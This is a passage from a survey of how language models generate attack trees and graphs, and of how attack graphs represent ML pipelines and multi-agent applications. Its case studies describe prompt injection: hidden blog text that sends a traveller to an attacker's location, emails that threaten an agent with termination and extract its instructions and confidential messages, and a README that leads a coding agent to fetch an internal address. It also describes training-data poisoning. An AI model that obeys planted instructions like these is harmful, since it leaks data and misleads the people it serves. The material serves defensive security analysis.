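In 2023, Gadyatskaya and Papuc compared attack trees written by ChatGPT with published ones. Sowka, Palade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the generation of hierarchical attack models from cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, concluded from that study that nobody could rely on ChatGPT for attack trees, certainly not at scale. They trained a much smaller network to predict from the descriptions of two CVEs whether they share a weakness type, so it could group flaws whose records have no CWE. They measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed links and false ones. F1 was between 94 and 100 for new pairings of flaws from the training data, but this is an easy test because the network can learn which group each flaw belongs to. It was between 60 and 87 when one flaw in the pair was unfamiliar,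 and between 37 and 77 when both were. The network also only groups flaws and doesn't produce the gates or goals of an attack tree.

### Asking a model for the whole tree

By 2026, researchers were building systems around general-purpose language models. The one in *ThreatForest*, from Amazon Web Services, starts from an application's source code:

1. A language-model agent reads the code and lists the application's services, data flows and login mechanisms.
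2. A second agent writes threats in a fixed pattern that covers who attacks, with what access, how, and with what result.
3. For each threat, another agent draws an attack tree.
4. A small text-matching model links each step to the ATT&CK technique with the most similar description.
5. A further agent writes a defence for each linked technique.

After each stage, ordinary code checks the form of the output, such as whether every step has a valid parent, and sends malformed output back. These checks can't detect a step that is well formed but wrong. Security experts can correct the work at three points.

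The researchers ran the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on seven sample applications, including a chatbot and a travel-booking service. It produced an average of 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored the results from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 good. The trees scored 0.64, but the panel considered only 29% of the links to ATT&CK defensible. In the chatbot's tree, the system linked an insider's existing access to a database, which is a condition rather than an action, to "Serverless Execution", a technique for running code on a cloud service.

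The researchers then gave the same model the same code and asked for everything in one go:

| | Full system | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Defensible links to techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

*ThreatForest* attributes the poor links to the text-matching model, which the single call did not use. The single call's 63% may be slightly high, because the panel ran on the same family of models that chose its techniques. The full system's main advantage is coverage. If every step had a link, the full system would give a reviewer about 70 defensible links and 170 poor ones, while the single call would give about 55 and 32. The 15 extra defensible links would come with about 140 more poor ones.

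The researchers also trained a filter on the panel's verdicts. About a quarter of the links in the test data were correct. The filter kept 39% of these, and 76% of all the links it kept were correct.

The system's probabilities have a weaker basis than its trees. It estimates each step's chance of success partly from how closely the step's wording resembles the linked technique, then combines the estimates up the tree. Similar wording doesn't make an attack more likely to work, and most of the links are wrong. The system also draws each threat's tree separately, so a step that serves two threats appears twice and could cause the same double counting as with the stolen laptop.

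### Where the model's knowledge runs out

Source code gives a model much of what it needs to know about an application. Outsiders rarely have that much information about a car, so they have to work from attacks on other cars. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can build attack graphs this way. They compiled a knowledge base from 12,786 CVEs and documents on 140 security incidents. For each test, they gave a model a description of a car's internal network and records of similar attacks, and asked for an attack graph.

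Pi and colleagues tested eight models on four published attacks on Jeep, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and BMW cars. They removed each attack's own records from the knowledge base and left out the car's make and model. Each model made ten attempts at each attack, for 320 runs in total.

The main score, out of 100, counts a step only if every earlier step is correct. A model that gets the first four steps of an eight-step attack right and the fifth wrong earns half the points for completeness, and one that gets the first step wrong earns none. Three proprietary models averaged 59, and five open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 39.

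The models did well at the beginning and end of an attack and badly in the middle. Steps for getting into the car were at least partly valid in 95% of runs, and steps for affecting its functions in 99%, compared with 15% for running the attacker's code and 33% for setting up a channel to control it. Pi and colleagues explain that cars have similar entry points and ways of controlling the brakes or steering, but the middle steps depend on the software of each car model. They think language models can list threat scenarios, but experts must check whether an attack is feasible.

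The average score was 66 for the BMW and 34 for the Jeep. Pi and colleagues attribute this gap to the level of detail in the reference attacks, since the BMW reference lists general parts such as a USB interface and the Jeep reference lists individual files. As support, they report that existing knowledge covered 89% of the BMW reference and 39% of the Jeep's. Their explanation is plausible, but this evidence is partly circular. The percentages come from a judge's comparison of the generated graphs with the references, so they partly measure the same success as the scores. A model can also score well simply because the reference is vague.

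At least one invented element, such as a non-existent CVE number or protocol, appeared in 77% of the graphs. The rate ranged from 53% for GPT-5.2 to 95% for Qwen3-Coder. A program could easily catch some of these errors by looking up every CVE number in the public list and comparing every component with the description of the car. A real CVE in a step where it doesn't apply would be much harder to spot.

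### Working out the routes first

Another system, DefenseWeaver, gives the language model less to work out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues presented it in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* at a conference in February 2026. Regulations require carmakers to do threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which analysts still do mostly by hand.

Engineers describe each component's hardware, software versions and connections in a structured file, and state where the attacker starts and which component is the target. An ordinary search program then finds every loop-free route from the starting point to the target. It splits the routes into pieces, each made up of one component, its incoming connections and one outgoing connection. One language-model agent writes a small attack tree for each piece. A second agent joins the small trees and requests a new version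 if two don't fit together. A third estimates how feasible each step is.

The model therefore doesn't have to infer which components connect. It fills in the details missing from Bryans and colleagues' template-based tree. For two cars with the same route to the door controller, the system suggested different steps because one had an outdated software library and the other had an exposed maintenance port.

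Yang and colleagues first considered giving the tree-writing agent similar past examples, but found that the examples could add steps for the wrong operating system. Instead, they fine-tuned the model on more than 1,000 small trees from experts.

The rule for combining feasibility scores is less sound. The third agent scores each step on time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, with higher scores for harder steps. At an OR gate, the system takes the child with the lowest total. At an AND gate or in a sequence, it appears to take the highest child score on each scale. Two steps in sequence that take a month each would then count as one month, although their times should be added.

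This rule can also choose the wrong branch. Suppose one option scores 4 for time and 0 for equipment, and the other scores 0 for time and 7 for equipment. The OR gate picks the first option, with a total of 4. If the attack also requires a step that scores 0 for time and 7 for equipment, the total becomes $4 + 7 = 11$. The attacker needs the equipment anyway, so the second option would have given a total of 7, and the rule overestimates the attack's difficulty.

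DefenseWeaver has the strongest practical evidence among these systems. Yang and colleagues used it on components from four real cars and confirmed 11 attack paths by penetration testing. The manufacturers and suppliers then fixed the flaws. The results don't show how many suggested paths failed, so they don't give an error rate.

Seven experts also drew trees for those four components, as well as for a drone and a ship's navigation system. They then scored the trees from 1 to 4 without knowing that a language model had written some of them. The language model's trees averaged 2.73 for novelty and 3.71 for how well they matched the system being analysed, against 1.33 and 2.58 for the experts' trees. Logic scores were close, at 3.62 and 3.43. The experts spent an average of 36 minutes on each tree, so this comparison is with quick drafts rather than full professional analyses.

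### Having a model write rules

A language model can also translate text into a formal language and leave another program to combine the results. *CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) uses models to turn CVE descriptions into actions for an AI planner, as Falco did with attack catalogues. For a flaw that lets an attacker crash a logging library with malicious data, the action's conditions would include a vulnerable version of the library and a system that accepts outside data, and its final effect would be denial of service.

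If the output has a syntax error or the planner finds no sequence of actions that reaches the goal, the program sends the planner's message back to the model, which gets up to three more tries. Cui and colleagues tested six models on 21 CVEs, using 12 variations of the prompt and settings. Across all 12 variations, GPT-5.5 produced valid syntax 86.9% of the time and a solvable problem 78.6% of the time. Half of the variations didn't use the planner's messages. Using them raised the share of valid syntax by up to 49 percentage points and the share of solvable problems by up to 41, depending on the model.

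A problem can be solvable but incorrect, because leaving out a condition, such as the login in the earlier two-machine example, makes a sequence easier to find. The feedback could encourage this mistake, because a model can make an unsolvable problem solvable by deleting a correct condition. The planner's messages cover only syntax and solvability, and Cui and colleagues leave feedback on meaning for future work.

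Each of their attack paths uses only one CVE. Joining the paths into a chain would require a common vocabulary across outputs. If one output lists the attacker's gain as "remote-code-execution" and another lists "has-shell" as a requirement, a planner won't connect them.

In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o write rules for MulVAL in advance, using a shared vocabulary that the models could extend only when strictly necessary. One layer of rules represents ATT&CK techniques, and a second connects the techniques to evidence that scanners can find in a web application, such as a login form or a vulnerable library. People inspected the rules relevant to web applications. For each application, three scanners supplied the facts and MulVAL derived the graph without a language model.

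In a test on 54 web security exercises with known weaknesses, MulVAL found a route to the goal in every exercise, in a median time of about 25 seconds including the scans. But in 24 exercises, none of the routes included a required weakness. The graphs covered all the required weaknesses in 28 exercises and half of them in the other two, so average coverage across the 54 exercises was 53.7%. On average, 83.9% of the routes in a graph didn't involve any required weakness.

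Reaching the goal was therefore a poor sign of quality. Some of the irrelevant routes could be real attacks that the exercise designers hadn't intended, but Stevanovic and Wachter did not test them. They also didn't measure how many of the rules were correct. The cause of a missed weakness could be a scanner, the translation of its findings into facts, or a missing rule, and the results don't show which was most common.

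### Which errors does each design remove?

If the email company asks a language model for a complete attack tree, the model might leave out the route through an employee's laptop, as the hand-drawn tree did. If the model writes a rule for each step instead, MulVAL will combine the rules and find the route, provided that the rules and the facts about the network are right.

The same design can turn one wrong rule into many errors in the graph. If the rule about opening attachments leaves out the condition that the employee trusts the sender, the graph will show that anyone who can email an employee can take over a laptop. In a network of 100 machines, one wrong rule about pairs of machines can add as many as 9,900 false connections.

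| Error | Model writes the whole tree | Model writes rules and a logic engine combines them |
|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow from the previous one | Can occur anywhere | Can occur only if a rule or fact is wrong |
| The output misses a combination of known steps | Can occur | Can't occur if the rules and facts are complete |
| The output includes a component that doesn't exist | Common unless a program checks the names | Unlikely if scanners supply the facts |
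| The same input gives different results | Can occur | Doesn't occur once the rules are fixed |
| A condition is missing or wrong | Affects one tree | Affects every graph that uses the rule |
| Nobody has recorded the weakness | The model may suggest it | The graph misses it unless a rule covers it |

The second design makes expert review easier. An expert could check MulVAL's original 24 rules once and reuse them on many networks. *ThreatForest* produced about 240 new steps for every application, which an expert would have to review after each run. Audinot and colleagues' formal checks could catch some errors in those trees, but the checks need a model of the system.

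Free generation is more useful for finding attacks that the rules don't cover, as the novelty scores for DefenseWeaver suggest. A team could ask a model for ideas, have experts turn the good ones into rules, and use a logic engine to apply the rules to the whole network. ATAG already extends MulVAL with rules for applications made of AI agents.

### How reliable are the scores?

Most of the evaluations depend partly on language models as judges. The test sets are small, and some of the models are old:

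| Source | Models that generated the results | Test set | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ThreatForest* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 applications | Language models |
| Pi and colleagues | 8 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4 attacks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks by two other models |
| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4 | 6 systems | 7 experts, plus penetration tests on 4 cars |
| Cui and colleagues | 6 models, including GPT-5.5 | 21 CVEs | A planner, DeepSeek-R1 and a text-similarity measure |
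| Stevanovic and Wachter | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o | 54 exercises | Comparison with known weaknesses |

On CVE2AP, DeepSeek-R1 judged 93.1% of GPT-5.5's attack paths correct in meaning, but only 53.8% passed the other automatic measure of meaning, which uses text similarity. The planner could solve 78.6%. If all these figures cover the same outputs, DeepSeek-R1 accepted at least 14.5% of the paths even though the planner couldn't solve them, since $93.1 + 21.4 - 100 = 14.5$. Some of these may have had only small syntax errors. The similarity measure may also be too strict, because a correct path can use different wording. People would need to check a sample of the paths to determine which figure is more accurate.

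*ThreatForest* reports high agreement among its panel of judges, but they could share the same blind spots. To check for this, a judge from a different model family rescored 56 items. On a five-level scale, the new judge was within one level of the panel 97.6% of the time and gave the same score about half the time. For links to techniques, the check covered only 14 items. Human experts could review the panel's scores, but the published figures are the panel's own.

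In Pi and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all the graphs and also received the highest average score, 64.8. Pi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash rescore the graphs for two of the four attacks. The rank correlations between judges were between 0.74 and 0.84, so the judges largely agreed on which graphs were better. This reduces the concern that Claude favored its own graphs, but correlation doesn't show whether a score of 59 is too generous.

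The models' training data may have included accounts of the attacks in these tests. Pi and colleagues found an average score of 47.8 without the knowledge base and 46.6 with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. They conclude that the models can draw on what they learned in training, and value the knowledge base mainly because it lets an analyst trace a step to its source. A car may still be identifiable after its name is removed, because the description lists its components. However, the models did worst on the well-known Jeep attack, which suggests that they weren't simply repeating published accounts. The 21 CVEs were also public, and experts had already modeled each one. Tests on flaws disclosed after a model's training would give better evidence of how it handles new ones.

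Pi and colleagues' 320 runs cover only four attacks, so their confidence intervals describe how much a model's results vary on these cars, not how it would do on other cars. In Stevanovic and Wachter's test, 52% of the 54 exercises had full coverage, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The exercises are also much simpler than a company's network, and only four required more than one kind of weakness.

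Most of these models are now out of date. GPT-4 dates from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 from late 2025. Even GPT-5.5, which Cui and colleagues call the latest flagship, has successors. Results varied widely between models. In Pi and colleagues' tests, the best model scored 64.8 and the worst 29.8, and in Cui and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B produced valid syntax 39.7% of the time, less than half as often as GPT-5.5. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, but they would still have to guess the middle steps of an attack on a car unless they had access to its software.

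## How are AI components represented in an attack graph?

MulVAL treats a model's training data as an ordinary file. If an attacker can change the data, the graph records that, but MulVAL has no rule for deriving the effects on the model. Changing a fraud detector's training data, for example, can change which payments a company approves, including on machines the attacker has never reached. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, described this gap and extended MulVAL to fill it, which they believed nobody had done before. They also criticised the software libraries that measure how easily an attacker can fool a model, because these ignore where the model runs, and a model that is easy to fool may still be hard to reach.

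### Adding a machine learning pipeline

Bitton and colleagues studied the machine learning platforms of Uber and Google and listed 15 parts that an attacker might target:

- seven that handle data: the main store of raw data, the programs that extract, validate, prepare and label it and choose which features to use, and the feature store, which holds the prepared inputs;
- six that produce the model: the training program, the model file, the repository of finished models, two rounds of checks on stored data, and a trial on a small share of live traffic;
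- two that operate it: the service that returns predictions and the program that monitors their quality.

In a production system these parts run automatically, so if the company retrains its model on fresh data, a change in the feature store can reach the live model without anyone approving it.

Attack graphs that include AI components describe an attacker by access and knowledge. Access ranges from controlling the whole pipeline to sending queries and seeing only the final answer. It also includes influence over a sensor, such as placing an object in front of a camera. Knowledge ranges from every detail of the pipeline to a general idea of what the model does. Rules derive some of the attacker's access and knowledge from the system's configuration. For example, an attacker who can read the model file knows the model, and if the model is public, every attacker knows it.

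The new rules state what each attack on a model requires. The one below covers poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading training examples so that the model later gets a chosen input wrong. It is slightly shortened and uses simpler names:

```
evasion(A, Model) :-
    vulModel(Model, transferability),
    taskKnowledge(A, Model), similarData(A, Model),
    vulModel(Model, poisoning),
    canWrite(A, trainingData), canWrite(A, labels),
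    retrainedContinuously(Model), canQuery(A, Model)
```

The first three conditions let the attacker build a substitute model from similar data and test the planted examples on it. Transferability means examples that mislead one model often mislead another with the same task. The remaining conditions let the attacker plant the examples, wait for retraining and then submit the chosen input.

### From a web server flaw to a corrupted model

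Bitton and colleagues tried the extension on a small network in which the company retrains its model every hour and skips the trial on live traffic. One path in the graph leads from a conventional flaw to the model:

1. The attacker connects to the company's website from the internet.
2. The attacker exploits a flaw in the Apache web server and gains control of it.
3. The firewall lets the web server connect to the feature store, so the attacker can now reach it too.
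4. The attacker uses an SQL injection flaw, which lets outsiders slip commands into a database query, to change the stored training data.
5. The training server builds the next model from the altered data, and the attacker submits the input that this model will get wrong.

Ordinary MulVAL could derive this path as far as the feature store, and the new rules add the last step. The graph also contains a much shorter path, in which the attacker queries the prediction service repeatedly until some input fools the model. Patching Apache would block the poisoning path but not this one, because the attacker uses only queries that the service allows.

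The risk of a path is the product of the likelihoods of its steps and its impact:

$$0.71 \times 0.61 \times 0.35 \times 0.66 \approx 0.10 \quad \text{(poisoning)} \qquad 0.61 \times 0.33 \approx 0.20 \quad \text{(queries)}$$

The likelihoods for the two conventional flaws are constants that an old version of CVSS assigns by attack complexity, and the attacks on the model use the same three constants. None is a measured success rate. The paper's general formula gives 0.35 to high-performing attacks and 0.71 to low-performing ones, whereas its example gives 0.35 to the low-performing poisoning attack. The example's version makes more sense, but under the formula the poisoning path would also score 0.20, leaving no reason to fix the query path first.

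The performance and impact ratings come from a severity score that Bitton and colleagues built as a counterpart to CVSS. Eight experts compared pairs of attributes, judging, for instance, whether it is harder to obtain data resembling the training set or to manipulate a sensor. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks that need only queries, such as copying a model by collecting its answers, scored highest. Poisoning scored low because the attacker must be able to write to the training data. This may be easy in a particular network, and the attack graph can show whether it is, so the risk calculation rightly leaves out the experts' ratings of access.

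The extension leaves one input to the analyst, who has to assert that the model is open to poisoning or evasion because Bitton and colleagues had no database of model weaknesses to consult. For conventional software, a scanner can report the equivalent, such as a web server running a vulnerable version of Apache.

### Adding agents

An application may contain several language-model agents that pass work to each other. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to such applications, with agents taking the place of machines. The analyst describes the application with these facts:

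| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent`, `outputAgent` | The agent receives the user's request, or produces the final answer or action |
| `execCode` | The agent can use a certain tool |
| `hacl` | One agent passes data directly to another, through short-term memory, long-term memory or by feeding its output to the other |
| `dataFlow` | Two agents exchange data indirectly, through shared storage |
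| `externalInteraction` | The agent exchanges data with something outside, such as a website or mail server |
| `llmEngine` | The agent runs on a certain model |
| `missingGuardrail` | The agent lacks a protection, such as a check on its input |
| `vulExists` | A certain attack works on a certain model |

In the original MulVAL, `execCode` and `hacl` describe machines, so an analyst who wants to include agents in the same graph would first have to rename these facts.

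Gandhi and colleagues found no standard equivalent of the CVE list for language models or agents, so they started the LLM vulnerability database (LVD) to use for `vulExists`. Each record names an attack, the exact model version, the technique in ATLAS and the risk category in a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It also lists the tools the model had, whether it could read or write with them, the impact, the severity, the source and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that worked in the source's tests. One record covers an attack on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, in which a single malicious document in the model's reference library makes it leak information. The attack worked in 64% of attempts.

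The database had 44 records for 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own experiments.

### From untrusted text to a harmful result

Gandhi and colleagues tested their rules on a trip planner with three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The attack's starting point is an instruction, slipped into the user's request, to prefer recommendations from a certain blog. The graph has three steps:

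1. The city selection agent takes the request and doesn't check its input, and the database lists an attack on GPT-4o-mini that uses malicious links. The agent is therefore open to prompt injection.
2. The travel research agent receives the first agent's output and can visit websites, and the database lists a matching attack on its model. It is therefore open to "excessive agency", meaning that it can do more than its task requires.
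3. The itinerary agent receives the research and writes the final answer, and its model is open to malicious content in retrieved pages. The result is misinformation.

In the test, the blog contained hidden text that praised a restaurant at coordinates the attacker had chosen, and the planner sent the traveller there. The last step only produces text, but the traveller may be physically harmed by following it.

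The graph does not show how the attacker's words got into the user's own request. MulVAL's rules start from a fact about where the attacker is, such as the internet, but the rules behind this graph include no fact about the attacker. They would therefore mark an input agent as open to injection even if only trusted staff could write to it. Adding a condition that an attacker can supply the text would fix this.

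The second case study, an automatic email responder, has the same problem in a form that could mislead a defender. An orchestrator agent passes work to four others, which fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer emails. The attacker first sends an email that threatens the categorising agent with termination and tells it to include its own instructions in its output. The answering agent then sends those instructions to the attacker. A second email, disguised as urgent work, asks for the subject, sender and opening words of recent messages marked "Sensitive" or "Confidential", and the answering agent sends those too.

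In the graph, this attack begins with prompt injection of the orchestrator, because that agent receives the user's request. But the attacker's text enters through the fetching agent. If the company added an input check that covered only the user's request, the graph would show no attack, even though the malicious emails would still arrive. The rule for the data leak also requires the earlier leak of instructions. An attacker who guessed how the application works could skip the first email, so if a defence stopped only the leak of instructions, the graph would omit an attack that was still possible.

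To rank paths, Gandhi and colleagues multiply the success rates of the steps. For the email responder, an attack that makes the model ignore its earlier context appears at three agents. If its success rate were 0.5, those steps would multiply the path's score by $0.5^3 = 0.125$. But all three agents run on the same model, so a text that works on one is probably more likely to work on the others, and the true figure could be much closer to 0.5. The rates also come from tests in other settings and may not hold for this application.

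The case studies show that MulVAL can represent attacks of this kind. They are weaker evidence that it can find new ones, since the researchers wrote the rules to match attacks they had already devised. The database would also limit what MulVAL could find. The trip planner's rules need three different records for one model, and with 44 records spread over 37 versions, at most three versions can have at least three records.

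### Prompt injection as an attack step

What an attacker gains from prompt injection depends on the system's configuration, as it does in MulVAL's rule for remote exploits. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for this weakness, describes the consequences as "entirely contextual". They may be no worse than an offensive reply, but an attacker may be able to run code if the model's output goes to a code interpreter.

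A minimal rule therefore needs to know what the agent reads and what it can do:

```
useTool(A, Tool) :-
    canPlaceText(A, Source), reads(Agent, Source), hasTool(Agent, Tool)
```

This is the email company's template for directing an assistant's tools, written in MulVAL's notation. An outsider can place text in the inbox, so under this rule the outsider can query customer records and send email.

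This rule doesn't mention the model's weaknesses. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and the rule follows that advice. The survey draws such attacks as a graph in which each edge names the technique and its preconditions, and marks where a defence could cut the path. In one example, a coding assistant reads a project's README file, finds a line telling it to download a program, and runs it.

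The two approaches lead to different defences. In ATAG, adding an input check makes the `missingGuardrail` fact false and removes the attack, although Dehghantanha notes that such checks are not yet reliable. Under the simpler rule, the check changes nothing, and the company has to remove one of the three facts, for example by giving the agent that reads the inbox no access to customer records. This rule overstates the danger from a model that nearly always resists the attack. An analyst could use the simpler rule to find the attack paths, then rank them by success rate.

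### What the public databases now cover

Since 2025, the gap has narrowed for software built around models. Black Kite's *The AI Factor*, citing the security company Trend Micro, reports more than 2,100 AI-related CVEs for 2025, 4.42% of the total. Many of these are probably conventional flaws. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category added to CWE in April 2026, notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities describe weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

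That category has only four entries: mishandling inputs altered to fool a recognition system, failing to check a generative model's output, prompt injection, and insecure settings for running a model. None covers poisoned training data or stolen models.

Prompt injection has had its own weakness type, CWE-1427, since November 2024. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed only 19 vulnerabilities under it, the newest from August 2026. One is a flaw in GitLab that let an attacker extract a private issue. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives the flaw a CPE name with a wildcard for the version and lists three ranges of affected versions separately. A generator that reads both the name and the ranges can place this flaw in a graph as easily as a flaw in a web server.

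The 19 records greatly understate how often prompt injection occurs. The record for the 2025 Copilot flaw used general injection types even though CWE-1427 already existed. That may be legitimate, because MITRE advises that another type may fit better when the problem is trusting third-party text. The classification of other recent flaws is also unpredictable. In three CVEs for the coding agent Roo-Code, the attacker's instructions arrive in code comments, a README file or the reply of an external tool, and all three are classified as "Code Injection". Two further CVEs describe nearly the same attack on different agents, in which a malicious coding standard makes the agent write unsafe database queries. One is classified as "SQL Injection" and the other as "Code Injection", so a fragment generator would put them under different weakness types.

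The generator would also struggle to build chains from CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, because it needs "can precede" links and the entry's only formal link is to its parent type, command injection. MITRE does give real examples of prompt injection leading to code execution or to requests to addresses the attacker chose, but it doesn't record these as formal links.

#### Flaws that don't fit a record

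Weaknesses in a model itself are a harder case. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts, poisoned data and data leakage look like vulnerabilities but don't meet the CVE definition. NVIDIA releases models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the CVE Board's minutes record a similar view from the programme's AI working group, which found that most issues arise in applications rather than models. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that the usual process fits badly because a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and because one attack may work on several companies' models.

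Vendors' policies also keep such flaws out of the databases. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of vendors had no disclosure policy, and that the rest most often excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and hallucinations.

| Flaw | Does it fit a CVE record? | Where a generator could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent writes files outside its project folder | Yes, with a product, a version and a fix | CVE |
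| A product lets outside text direct its assistant | Usually, though a cloud service may have no version number | CVE, under varying weakness types |
| A model follows a certain jailbreak in 64% of attempts | Poorly, because the result depends on the test and a patch may not exist | A database such as LVD |
| A company's own assistant can both read strangers' email and query customer records | No, because only that company has it | A description of the system |
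| Someone has altered a company's training data | No, for the same reason | The company's own logs or tests |

ATLAS and the OWASP lists describe general attack methods. Gandhi and colleagues found that they don't list which model versions an attack affects, so an analyst can use them to write rules but not to fill in `vulExists`. In March 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* still described such catalogues as incomplete or inconsistent, and reported that AI lacked a widely accepted standard for classifying weaknesses.

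OWASP has drafted a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. It starts from a CVSS score, raises it according to ten factors that make an agent more dangerous, then adjusts for current threats and existing defences. According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, and its final score reflects what the agent can do and access in its environment. Because an attack graph already shows what an agent can reach, also using the AIVSS score as the weight of a step would count the agent's tools twice.

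### Building the graph from the agent's code

ATAG relies on a person to list the agents, tools and connections. Several systems from 2026 extract them from source code instead. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, also test the resulting paths by running the agent. Their program works in four stages:

1. It reads the code and draws a graph whose nodes are functions, model calls, tools and memory, and whose edges are calls and flows of data.
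2. It attaches possible weaknesses to the nodes, using public vulnerability databases and a scan by a language model. It also attaches the agent's defences, such as input checks and requests for human approval.
3. It traces paths from the places where outside text enters to sensitive operations, such as running a command or changing a file, and removes duplicates.
4. For each path, a language model writes an attack and a conversation of up to five turns that leads the agent to the right point. The program runs the conversation and looks for a security violation, and experts review the findings.

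On five open-source coding agents, this produced 70 paths and 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 12 had received CVE numbers. They include the Roo-Code flaws and the two coding-standard flaws above. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent. The number of weaknesses did not reliably predict the number of paths. Goose had 303 suspicious nodes and 12 paths, while Aider had 60 nodes and 19 paths.

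One of the flaws in Aider shows how the graph helps by connecting two weaknesses. Aider can fetch web pages mentioned in a text, but neither the function that finds an address in the text nor the one that downloads the page checks whether the address is internal. The program combined these weaknesses in a test where a README file presented an internal address of the cloud provider as ordinary documentation, and Aider requested it. The attack is less automatic than the path suggests, because the simulated user had also asked Aider to fetch that address, and Aider asks for confirmation first. In an attack tree, the user's cooperation would be a separate step under a SAND gate.

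Lv and colleagues also tested the program on 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms, while the same language model alone found at most two in each of three attempts. The program missed five, so an agent isn't necessarily safe when the program finds nothing. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five coding agents.

Other programs build similar graphs without running every attack. *AgentFlow* (2026) uses one type of graph for agents written in different frameworks, and found 238 places where text from a prompt could reach a tool unsafely. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) looks at how each tool uses an operation, because tools that run the same system command can differ in how dangerous they are. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) adds records of what the agent did while running, so an auditor can trace whether a malicious input reached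 its memory or another agent. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) works from architecture diagrams instead. It adds a category for attacks on agents to the STRIDE checklist but does not draw an attack graph.

Graphs drawn from code cover only the program, so they don't show who can edit the README file or what else is on the developer's laptop. MulVAL handles facts like these well, and the two approaches could be combined. For example, one of the Roo-Code flaws lets an attacker's patch change files outside the project folder. If an analyst entered this flaw into MulVAL as a fact, along with the laptop and its user, MulVAL could apply its existing Trojan horse rule and extend the graph through the company's network.

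## What happens to the model when the system or the attacker adapts?

An attack tree or graph describes one system at one moment. Some systems reconfigure themselves while running, companies replace the models behind their assistants, and attackers switch methods when one stops working. Any of these changes can make a correct diagram out of date.

### Weaknesses that exist only during a change

A self-adaptive system usually has two parts. One does the work, such as flying a drone or serving web pages. The other monitors it, decides whether something should change, plans the change and carries it out. In *Towards Model Co-Evolution Across Self-Adaptation Steps for Combined Safety and Security Analysis*, Witte, Groner and colleagues (2022) point out that the system may be vulnerable while a change is under way, even if it is safe before and after.

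In their example, a ground station sends commands to a drone over WiFi. When the signal gets too weak, the system switches to longer-range radio, and the station then orders the drone to fly back. Before the station sends that order, an attacker can send a false one if the channel accepts unauthenticated messages. The radio link has no authentication, and the attacker can bypass authentication in the control protocol, MAVLink 2.0, by forcing a downgrade to an older version. On WiFi, the network's encryption would still block this attack, so a tree for the normal configuration doesn't include it.

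Witte and colleagues write each step of a change as a rule that edits a model of the system, for example by deleting the link between "commands" and "WiFi" and adding one to "radio". They propose generating an attack tree for every state these rules can reach. Their plan leaves out time and probability, although they note that a slow attack is unlikely to succeed against a weakness that lasts only briefly. But an attacker may be able to choose when the weakness appears, since a weak signal triggers the switch to radio and jamming the WiFi would cause one.

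In *Towards Secure Architectural Adaptation*, Khakpour, Skandylas and colleagues (2019) generated attack graphs for systems in the middle of a change. They added known vulnerabilities to a formal description of the system, used MulVAL to build the graph, and calculated security metrics for each change the system could make. They tested this on a small document store and on ZNN, a news site that researchers use as a standard test case.

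Security was one factor in choosing a change, alongside goals such as speed. In 2021, Skandylas and Khakpour gave it more weight. According to Skandylas's *Design and Analysis of Self-protection*, their program uses model checking to estimate how secure each available strategy is, ranks the strategies, and applies the most secure one.

Defenders can also alter a system regularly so that attackers have less time to exploit what they find, an approach called moving-target defence. Ballot et al. (2022) study how often to make these changes, since frequent changes cost money and may degrade the service. If an attack takes six uninterrupted hours, changing the system every four hours stops it, but changing it every eight hours may not.

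### Joining attack trees to fault trees

For a drone, the worst outcome is usually a crash rather than a data leak. An attack-fault tree therefore puts an accident at the root and allows both failures and attacks below it. In an example from Pekaric and colleagues, a drone hits a person if a rotor is damaged (probability 0.7), the software miscalculates the route (0.2), or an attacker floods the drone's communication channel. The flooding requires the attacker to identify the receiving components (0.1) and generate enough traffic (0.8). With these illustrative numbers, the probability at the root is

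$$1 - (1-0.7)(1-0.2)(1-0.1 \times 0.8) \approx 0.78$$

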